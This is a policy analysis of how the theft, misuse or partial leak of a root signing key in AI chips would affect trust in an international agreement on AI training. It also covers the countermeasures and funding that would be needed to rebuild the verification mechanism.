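Suppose, for illustration, that one government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another is secretly breaking a limit on AI training. The other state's chips send signed reports of what they have done. A state that is breaking the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a check of these reports, and an honest state always passes.

In 1,000 cases like this, 100 states would be violators and 900 would be honest. All 900 honest states would pass, and so would five violators. A pass therefore cuts the estimated chance of a violation from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent (5 in 905).

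A violator with a stolen key can forge its reports and always pass the checks that rely on them. An independent verification layer, such as physical inspection, would still catch some violators. The table assumes that this layer misses 30 per cent of violators and never flags an honest state.

| Checks in use | Violators that pass, out of 100 | All states that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that a state that passed is cheating |
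|---|---|---|---|
| Chip check, key secure | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| Chip check, key stolen | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Chip check, key stolen, with an independent layer | 30 | 930 | 3% |
| Chip check, key secure, with an independent layer | 1.5 | 901.5 | 0.2% |

If the key is stolen and there is no other check, a pass on the chip check gives the government no information, and its estimate of the risk stays at 10 per cent. The independent layer lowers that estimate to 3 per cent, even though it is much weaker than the chip check was before the theft. If the government will stay in the agreement only while the risk is below 5 per cent, it will leave unless it has the independent layer.

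The result depends on the two checks being independent in two ways. First, the theft must not weaken the second check. If inspectors used the chips' location reports to choose which buildings to visit, false reports would send them to the wrong places. If 80 per cent of violators then got past the inspectors, the estimate would be about 8 per cent instead of 3.

Second, a violator that fools one check must be no more likely to fool the other. The last row of the table multiplies 5 per cent by 30 per cent, which is correct only if this holds. If the five violators skilful enough to fool the chip check could all fool the inspectors too, inspection would catch no additional violators while the key was secure.

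The example also assumes that honest states always pass, so a failed check proves guilt. In practice, someone who stole a firmware key might make an honest state's chips send false reports. A guilty state could then claim that this had happened to its own chips, and other members could not easily tell whether it was lying. A compromise would therefore make cheating harder to prove as well as harder to rule out.

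### A rival steals an American company's key

An agreement might rely on Nvidia's chips, with Nvidia holding the root key that certifies them. Chinese intelligence could then secretly copy the key, and the United States might not find out until a year later.

The American government would lose confidence most quickly, and by more than the table suggests. The theft is evidence that China may have been planning to cheat, so the starting estimate would rise above 10 per cent. At 40 per cent, a state that passed the independent layer would still have about a 17 per cent chance of being a violator. But the theft would not prove that China had broken the limit, because espionage services also steal secrets in case they become useful. American officials would need evidence of what China had signed with the key, but a forged signature looks exactly like a genuine one.

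China would lose much less assurance about the United States, because it had little to begin with. Washington could always have pressed Nvidia to certify false chips for an American data centre. When a company in one member state holds the key, the key can help that state check the other members, but they have to take that state's own reports largely on trust. Other countries in the agreement would be worse off than either China or the United States, since they had relied on reports from both and could not know whether the thief had shared the key.

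The theft of a key would give American opponents of the agreement their best excuse to leave. They could say that China had negotiated in bad faith and that replacing the key would not change that. China could deny responsibility and argue that a company unable to guard its key should not certify chips in Chinese data centres. Members might never learn who took the key, just as nobody identified the intruders at Vodafone Greece, and if they could not agree on who was responsible, they would probably disagree about whom to punish.

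The technical repair would start with a new root key and new certificates for the chips in Nvidia's records. Until the repair was complete, inspectors would have to count chips and look for undeclared ones. They would also have to examine the period before anyone noticed the theft, when the agreement had depended on reports that might have been false. None of this would satisfy the United States unless China, while under accusation, accepted more inspection than before.

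Whoever discovered the compromise would also have to tell the other members. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep a theft secret so it can watch how the thief uses the key, and a company may keep quiet in the hope of avoiding embarrassment, as DigiNotar did. The new incident channel might not cover a stolen chip key, because EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to give prompt warning of serious incidents involving its own models. An agreement could require notice within a few days and specify which inspections would follow, so that members would not have to negotiate the next step when they were least able to.

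### The keyholder's own government misuses the key

Now suppose that nobody steals the key, but the American government orders Nvidia to sign firmware that copies data from chips in Chinese data centres, and a former employee reveals it.

This time China would lose confidence, along with every other country that used the chips. The signed reports might still be accurate, but each state would learn that taking part exposed its companies and perhaps its armed forces to American spying. That would worry them more than undetected cheating by another member, which is all that the probability example measures. A government can reasonably leave an agreement that verifies compliance perfectly if membership does the country too much harm.

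If the United States used the root key to spy, China would have proof of the kind of back door it alleged in the H20, and so an excuse to leave the agreement. A state that had been cheating could also expel inspectors and blame the spying. The United States could not easily object, because its own spying would have damaged the agreement, just as it damaged the UN inspections in Iraq by using them to eavesdrop.

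A new key would not fix this, because the same company would hold it under the same government. Other members would want the key moved out of sole American control, a way to examine firmware before it reached their chips, and probably compensation. They might also insist on hardware they had helped to design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a bloc that built a licence mechanism could include a deliberate flaw that let it restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They expect that sufficiently suspicious states might accept only a completely new design, developed together, with every choice explained. Developing one would take years, so the agreement would have to rely on other checks in the meantime or lapse.

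### How allies treated the NSA after Dual EC

A dispute over encryption standards suggests that technical experts in friendly countries might not readily forgive an American abuse, even if their governments would do so more easily than China.

Encryption software creates keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In the 2000s the NSA designed a random-number generator called Dual Elliptic Curve, or Dual EC, that relied on two published constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict the generator's output. This resembled a root key, because every device using Dual EC would contain the public constants and one party might hold the matching secret.

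The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which national delegations agree on technical standards, adopted Dual EC in November 2005, according to *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* by Ashur and Luykx. Mathematicians showed in 2007 that Dual EC could hide a back door. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in which the agency treated the adoption as a success and sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". ISO later withdrew its endorsement.

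In 2014 the American delegation asked ISO to approve two more NSA designs, Simon and Speck. These were ciphers for small devices with little computing power, and their only connection with Dual EC was their designer. For *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, Menn (2017) interviewed a dozen current and former delegates and read some of their e-mails. More than a dozen experts feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said he did not trust the designers. A German delegate asked how companies could be expected to use algorithms from a source that had recently compromised an ISO standard.

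The NSA made concessions in 2017, distributing a 22-page explanation of the designs and dropping the weakest versions. A ballot that summer advanced the remaining versions by a single vote, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed. But the agency's representatives would not say whether they knew of attacks that academics had not published. Support fell below two-thirds in the next ballot. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

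Nobody had broken the full ciphers. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* states that the agency knows of no way to exploit them and that more than 70 research papers support their security. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that the ciphers contained back doors. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported them but told Menn that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent".

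Distrust was one reason for the vote, but opponents also complained that the designers had published too little about their reasoning, that industry had not adopted the ciphers and that similar ones already existed. Countries that already had acceptable ciphers gave up very little by refusing two more, whereas allies that wanted advanced AI chips in 2026 had few suppliers to choose from.

The delegates also kept supporting shared encryption standards but stopped assuming that one designer was acting in good faith, much as browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's signatures but kept web certificates. This is encouraging for an AI agreement if another institution can take over the key, but it is a bad sign for any plan in which the United States abuses a key, apologises and keeps it. The NSA's critics still cited Dual EC more than three years after the leak, when the agency was proposing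 a different product.

### One share of a joint key leaks

In a third scenario, five governments each hold a share of the key, and any three can jointly produce a signature without assembling the key in one place. One government then announces that hackers have copied its share.

Strictly, this is not yet a root key compromise, because the thief cannot sign anything. The chip check still works, and in the earlier example the estimate after a pass would stay at 0.6 per cent. The other members would mainly lose confidence in the careless government, but they would also have to ask whether two more shares had already leaked.

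A second invented calculation shows the size of that worry. Suppose each of the five shares has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen over some period, independently of the others, and a single ordinary key with the same protection has the same chance. The chance that a thief gets at least three of the five shares is about 0.1 per cent. Once one share is known to be stolen, the thief needs any two of the remaining four, and the chance rises to about 1.4 per cent. That is about twelve times as high, but still much lower than the 5 per cent for the single key.

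If all five governments kept their shares in the same model of signing device, one flaw could expose every share, as one faulty software library did with Estonia's identity cards. Using devices from different makers would be safer, although the governments would have more equipment to test.

A single leaked key would give members only a weak excuse to leave, since the agreement would have worked as designed. A government that already wanted to leave might demand that the others expel the careless key holder, then withdraw when they refused. The leak would be more dangerous if the holder had hidden it, because the other members would then doubt every holder's assurances.

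The repair depends on how the designers divided signing authority. If the shares belong to a single private key, the holders can jointly create new shares of that key. The stolen share does not combine with the new ones, and the chips need no change because the public key stays the same. But the holders must delete enough of their old shares, or a thief could still collect those.

A cruder design gives each government its own complete key, fixes all five public keys in the chip, and requires three valid signatures. A thief who steals one government's private key can then always supply one of the three signatures, unless the chip can retire the matching public key. Both designs protect against one theft, but only the first can be fully repaired without new hardware or a spare key.

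### Several layers of verification

Researchers have proposed three main ways to stop one compromise from ruining an agreement. The broadest is to avoid depending on chips alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and argue that each could be sufficient by itself if states built it fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
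| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for a site's activity | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
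| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Other states cannot easily verify the findings |

States could fit some taps and sensors to existing AI chips, so after a key theft a data centre might regain credible checks without replacing the chips that carried the compromised key. If a tap already existed, the government in the illustration would not have to wait several years for new chips.

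The proposal's greatest difficulty is that its technical layers are largely unbuilt. Baker and colleagues say that states will probably be able to circumvent the chip, tap and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress. If a key leaked soon, states would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, whose effectiveness nobody can measure in advance. The layers may also be less independent than they look. Taps must prove that their readings are genuine, and if the same authority certified the chips and the taps, one stolen key could defeat both.

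Physical inspection fills part of this gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They argue that greater access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, similarly finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. These conclusions assume that governments will grant access, and a state that feels falsely accused after a key theft may be less willing to do so. Even with access, inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing.

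### Hardware that shows tampering

Tamper evidence, the standard Ansari recommends, is sensible for attacks on the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and imaging perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, so the method is much better at exposing large schemes than small ones.

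Stealing a root key leaves no mark on any chip. The thief copies the key from an authority's signing system, possibly on another continent, and can then forge signatures that the chips accept as valid. Inspectors could dismantle every device in a data centre and find nothing wrong. Tamper-evident hardware therefore doesn't protect an agreement against this attack, which would compromise all the chips at once, though it protects against almost every other.

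The same principle can extend to the signing system. Representatives of several states could watch the signing room, and the signing device could record each signature in logs that different governments store separately. These logs would reveal misuse of the official device, but they would miss anything a thief signed elsewhere with a copied key unless verifiers rejected unlogged signatures, as some browsers do with certificates.

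Ansari also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, so a promise of tamper evidence is hard to test. Governments would choose the standard before engineers had shown which attacks leave traces.

### Approval shared between governments

Petrie and colleagues would let a quorum of states approve the rules that AI chips enforce. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action if a verification system can also be used to punish violations.

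This addresses the second scenario better than more layers or tamper evidence would, because the American government could not misuse a key that it did not fully control. Aarne and Petrie go further and suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each rival bloc. Each side would need to trust only its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. They think the extra hardware might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which they do not think would rule out the design.

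Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but makes it easier for governments to block a decision. If five governments hold shares of the key and any three can sign, a thief needs three shares to forge a signature, and three governments must refuse to block one. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five shares, but any one government can block every signature. A simple majority would not satisfy rivals, because three allies could approve rules against the other two. The United States and China would each insist on a veto, and each would have to accept the other's.

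A veto is tolerable when members are writing new rules slowly. It is much more dangerous when chips need regular licences or updates to keep working, because one government could threaten to shut down everyone's data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider letting existing rules last longer when approvers disagree, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. That would keep the chips running, but a state that benefited from a weakness could delay the repair. For example, the update that retires a stolen key might need the approval of the government suspected of stealing it.

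## Whether governments and chip makers would pay for the next generation

If a compromised key is fixed in the silicon and the chip has no spare, the repair requires new chips, and someone has to pay to build a better mechanism into them. Makers of secure processors have kept developing new versions after researchers broke the old ones, including in 2025. But their customers wanted the protection for themselves, whereas many owners of AI chips would be glad if a government's control failed.

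Nvidia and its rivals will release new AI chips anyway, so after a compromise they and their governments would only have to decide whether to include the mechanism again. The extra circuitry need not cost much. Ansari reports that 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The larger costs would be engineering, testing and any sales lost to competitors whose chips lacked the mechanism.

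### Secure processors and their broken keys

Computers can encrypt data while storing or sending it, but normally have to decrypt it to work on it. Processors with confidential computing also protect data in use, by encrypting the memory and isolating the customer's program. Even the cloud company running the server should not be able to read the data. The customer can use attestation to check that the protection is on.

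Intel sells two trusted execution environments. SGX protects part of an application, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. AMD sells SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers similar protection on its AI chips. Almost every cloud service uses this technology, as do banks and defence contractors, according to an Ars Technica passage that Georgia Tech reposted.

In autumn 2025, researchers used about $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel servers in two attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer who works with these products, says that attestations forged with the keys passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. SecurityWeek reports that the second attack also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relied on the server's processor. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used that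 attack outside the laboratory.

These attacks required physical access and exposed only the keys of individual machines, so they were not root key compromises. A closer parallel came in April 2026, when a researcher claimed to have found a single key that unlocks the separate SGX key in each chip of an older Intel line. Intel (2026) replied that the problem affected only that line and its successor, including products it no longer supported, and that TDX was safe. A leaked key does less commercial damage if newer products do not depend on it.

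### Fixes, exclusions and new products

Intel and AMD generally repair flaws that an update can fix. In November 2026 researchers published two attacks on AMD's servers, one of which let a server's operator forge attestation reports. AMD had fixes dated 12 August and planned to send server makers further updates by December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes the company's standing procedure for such repairs. Once a server's operator has installed an update, remote parties can use attestation to confirm that it is installed.

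The weakness behind the 2025 attacks was in the hardware's design, so no update could fully repair it. Intel and AMD said that physical attacks were out of scope, meaning that they had not designed the products to resist them. AMD said it had no plans to provide a remedy, and Intel repeated its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia also excluded physical attacks, even though it had told customers that its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers", as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) pointed out. In September 2026 another team broke the protection on current Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than $200 to build, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes.

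In October 2026 Intel announced that its next server processor, Diamond Rapids, would be the last to include SGX. TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says the processor is due in 2027. Intel had already removed SGX from newer consumer processors, and a support representative told a customer at the time that there were no plans to drop it from servers.

But Intel is replacing SGX rather than abandoning the general approach. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s and is expanding TDX to meet demand from cloud and AI customers. The 2025 attacks had also broken TDX, so the switch did not protect against them.

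AMD is investing in protection against some physical attacks. In the same week that the two attacks on its servers became public, it announced a line of tamper-resistant chips, each with a second layer of silicon that detects interference and prevents the chip from starting. AMD expects to sell them for defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology, according to Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*. PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026) gives 2027 for samples and 2028 for production. AMD evidently believes that some customers will pay for this kind of security, although these are not the chips on which companies train large AI models.

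Cloud companies and their customers have mostly relied on other safeguards to cover the weakness. Meta said that WhatsApp had added protections that would stop an attacker with a stolen key from impersonating its servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon and concludes that customers of all three still have to trust the operator. That trust has some basis, because guards and biometric locks make the servers hard for outsiders to reach. Protection can also be worth buying even if it only makes an attack more expensive. The paper quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who says the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over a customer's data.

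It is hard to say how much customers paid for that protection, because they bought processors mainly to run their software. Continued sales could reflect demand for computing power as much as confidence in the security.

### Why owners of AI chips may behave differently

In 2026 AMD quietly removed memory encryption from some consumer processors through a firmware update. After users objected, the company promised to restore it in July (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*). Those users had lost a feature that protected their data, but AI companies seem unlikely to campaign for the return of an operating licence that limited what they could do with their own chips.

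The owner of a governed chip may also be the attacker. Intel could treat physical attacks as out of scope because most of its customers relied on a cloud company to guard the building. A regulator could not do so without giving up much of the mechanism's purpose, because the company guarding the building would be the one the rules are meant to restrain. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that commercial products are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The next generation of governed chips would need stronger protection than most commercial buyers have asked for.

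Some blockchain networks come closer to this situation, because strangers run the servers and may profit from cheating. Researchers demonstrated the first of the 2025 attacks against four such networks. They advised the networks to stop accepting unknown operators based on attestation alone, but did not recommend abandoning the processors. The equivalent for AI chips would be to keep attestation but also have someone check who holds the hardware.

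Some hardware can serve both the owner and the regulator. CNAS notes that leading AI developers want better hardware security to protect their models from theft, and that much of the research would also strengthen governance mechanisms. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* compares trustworthy checks to the odometer in a used car, which helped honest sellers as well as buyers, who had hesitated when they had to take the seller's word for the mileage. An AI company could similarly want to prove how it had trained a model. Attestation therefore has a potential source of private funding that location checks and operating licences mostly lack.

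### What each funder would gain

A chip maker would probably replace a stolen firmware key at its own expense, because all its customers depend on that key to keep malicious software off their chips. It would have much less reason to pay for a new licence-signing key. Lawful owners would lose little if the old one leaked, and the maker might sell more chips if they didn't need licences.

The main commercial attraction of these mechanisms for chip makers is foreign sales. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need sweeping bans, and American companies could earn more. A compromise would weaken this argument just when a chip maker had to decide whether to invest again, because the company would be asking the government to relax a ban by relying on a mechanism that had just failed.

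If the chip maker passed on its costs, buyers would pay higher prices. A company with few other suppliers might accept this to keep getting chips, and it would gain if the redesign also protected its AI models. A buyer that could get chips without the control would have less reason to pay, especially if the compromise had convinced it that the control was also a security risk.

The mechanism would give Congress a way to enforce export rules with fewer inspectors. Congress could fund some of the research, or make companies pay by requiring the mechanism in their chips. CNAS suggests the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as one funder and names two existing DARPA hardware projects that could be relevant. Congress could therefore support early research without creating a new institution, though it would still have to approve DARPA's budget.

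Allied governments already pay for some of this work. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG report by Aarne and Petrie. Allies have good reason to contribute if the result gives them a share in controlling the keys. If an American company had just lost a key, or the American government had abused one, allies would probably be more willing to fund a shared design than another American one.

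European governments may also want secure processors to protect their own data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the technology as important to Europe's plans for sovereign cloud services, though it also reports a weakness in how some products use attestation. That interest could support research into better hardware, but a government that wants to keep its data out of American hands might not want a chip that needs an American licence.

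### How long support would have to last

CNAS estimated that developing a new mechanism would take 18 months to four years, assuming a serious effort by leading chip firms. Ansari cites a further four years for deployment, so the mechanism would take 5.5 to 8 years to reach wide use.

AMD's tamper-resistant chips will not enter production until 2028, even though they extend an existing product line, so 18 months looks optimistic for a major redesign. However, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post on these forecasts, takes about a year off the CNAS estimate, citing start-ups that are already working on the problem. One of them, Tamper Sec, makes physical protection that data centres can add to existing servers. The author is very uncertain about the adjustment, partly because chip makers might have to start again if they built the protection into the chip itself.

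Scher and Thiergart give a shorter estimate for a narrower task. They think engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

| Kind of repair | Development | Time to wide use afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardened mechanism in the chip | 1.5–4 years | About 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| The same, with a year less development | 0.5–3 years | About 4 years | 4.5–7 years |
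| New key in a design that is otherwise sound | Much shorter | About 4 years | Little more than 4 years |
| External device fitted to existing chips | Under 2 years | Depends on manufacture and installation | No firm estimate |

The estimates differ mainly because external devices can be deployed before owners buy new chips. The shorter figure also leaves out the time needed to make and install the devices. Scher and Thiergart assume committed support from important decision-makers and a major role for governments in AI development. A root key compromise would put that support in doubt. They also warn that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used.

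If development of a new mechanism began in January 2027 and took 5.5 to 8 years to reach wide use, the mechanism would be widely used by some point between mid-2032 and January 2035. The United States would hold one or two presidential elections and two to four congressional elections in that time. If someone then stole the key, and the key was the only part of the design that had to change, most chips in use might not carry the new key until between 2036 and 2039.

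American policy on AI has often changed faster than that. In October 2023 an executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain size, and in January 2025 the next administration revoked it. The government's attempt to promote key escrow lasted about six and a half years, from the Clipper announcement to the end of most export restrictions.

Governments that agree on a problem can support a fix long enough to complete it. After inspectors exposed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's members took until 1997 to approve stronger inspection powers, and most stayed committed to the effort. But they could use the existing inspections in the meantime. An AI regime would need some comparable protection while it waited for new chips, or its supporters would be paying for years without getting any assurance.

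Ansari also notes that governments can impose these mechanisms because only a few companies and countries can produce advanced AI chips, and that this advantage is shrinking. The first generation could take about as long to develop as the advantage lasts, so there might not be time for a second. If by 2036 buyers could get comparable chips without the controls, a chip maker would have little commercial reason to fund another generation.

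### What would make renewed funding likelier

A legal mandate would prevent a chip maker from gaining an advantage over its domestic rivals by leaving the mechanism out. It would also give companies a reason to finish the work after public attention had moved on. But not every mandate would make someone pay for a new key after a theft. The Chip Security Act, for example, would let the government fall back on audits instead. A stricter law would secure the spending, but companies might do only the minimum, and foreign competitors could still ignore it.

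Better market access could persuade a chip maker to pay willingly. In 2024 CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", under which the Commerce Department would promise companies better access to foreign markets if they built in specified security features. The department might agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or to relax its policy of normally refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. The promise would cost no public money, and the company would get a clear return on its investment.

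However, a company has to believe that the promise will still hold when the work is finished. The American government reversed its policy on H20 sales to China within about three months in 2025. Nvidia could spend four years building a mechanism to satisfy one administration, only for the next to close the market. Foreign governments can also limit sales, as China did when it discouraged purchases of the H20. A commitment written into a contract or a law would be more convincing than an agency's policy, but Congress might not want to bind itself after a breach.

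CNAS expects chip companies to do most of the development, because the mechanisms have to go into commercial products. It suggests that outside laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures and that the government could offer a prize for finding weaknesses in existing AI chips. Baker and colleagues also list philanthropists and government AI safety institutes as possible funders. Research funded this way could continue if companies lost interest, and the results could be available to several manufacturers. The funding would not pay for a production line or make anyone buy the chips.

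Governments can also help by promising to buy the product, but this is risky if they are the only willing customer. AT&T won government orders for its Clipper telephones, but most of the phones sat in storage. Governments would do better to tie AI chip purchases to security they need anyway. A defence ministry that wants to protect its own models could pay for stronger attestation and tamper resistance, and commercial buyers might later accept the same design.

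Planning for replaceable keys from the start would reduce the new funding needed. Intel has developed a partial example for secure processors. The company or data centre that operates a server can sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. Resetting the machine gives it a new identifier and invalidates statements tied to the old one. According to the assessment that describes this scheme, it is optional, and the software for using it had not yet appeared. The scheme could help after someone extracted one machine's attestation key, but not if someone stole the root key on which all the checks depended.

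To recover from a root key compromise without new hardware, an AI chip would need a spare root key, or a key shared between several holders who could replace a stolen share. The design team would have to pay for this before any breach, when it would be easy to cut from the budget because it doesn't improve the chip's performance. A mandate could require it at that stage. This would be a better use of political support than relying on a later Congress to fund a redesign, because the law would need to pass only once and the first generation of chips could already be repairable, as Estonia's identity cards were.
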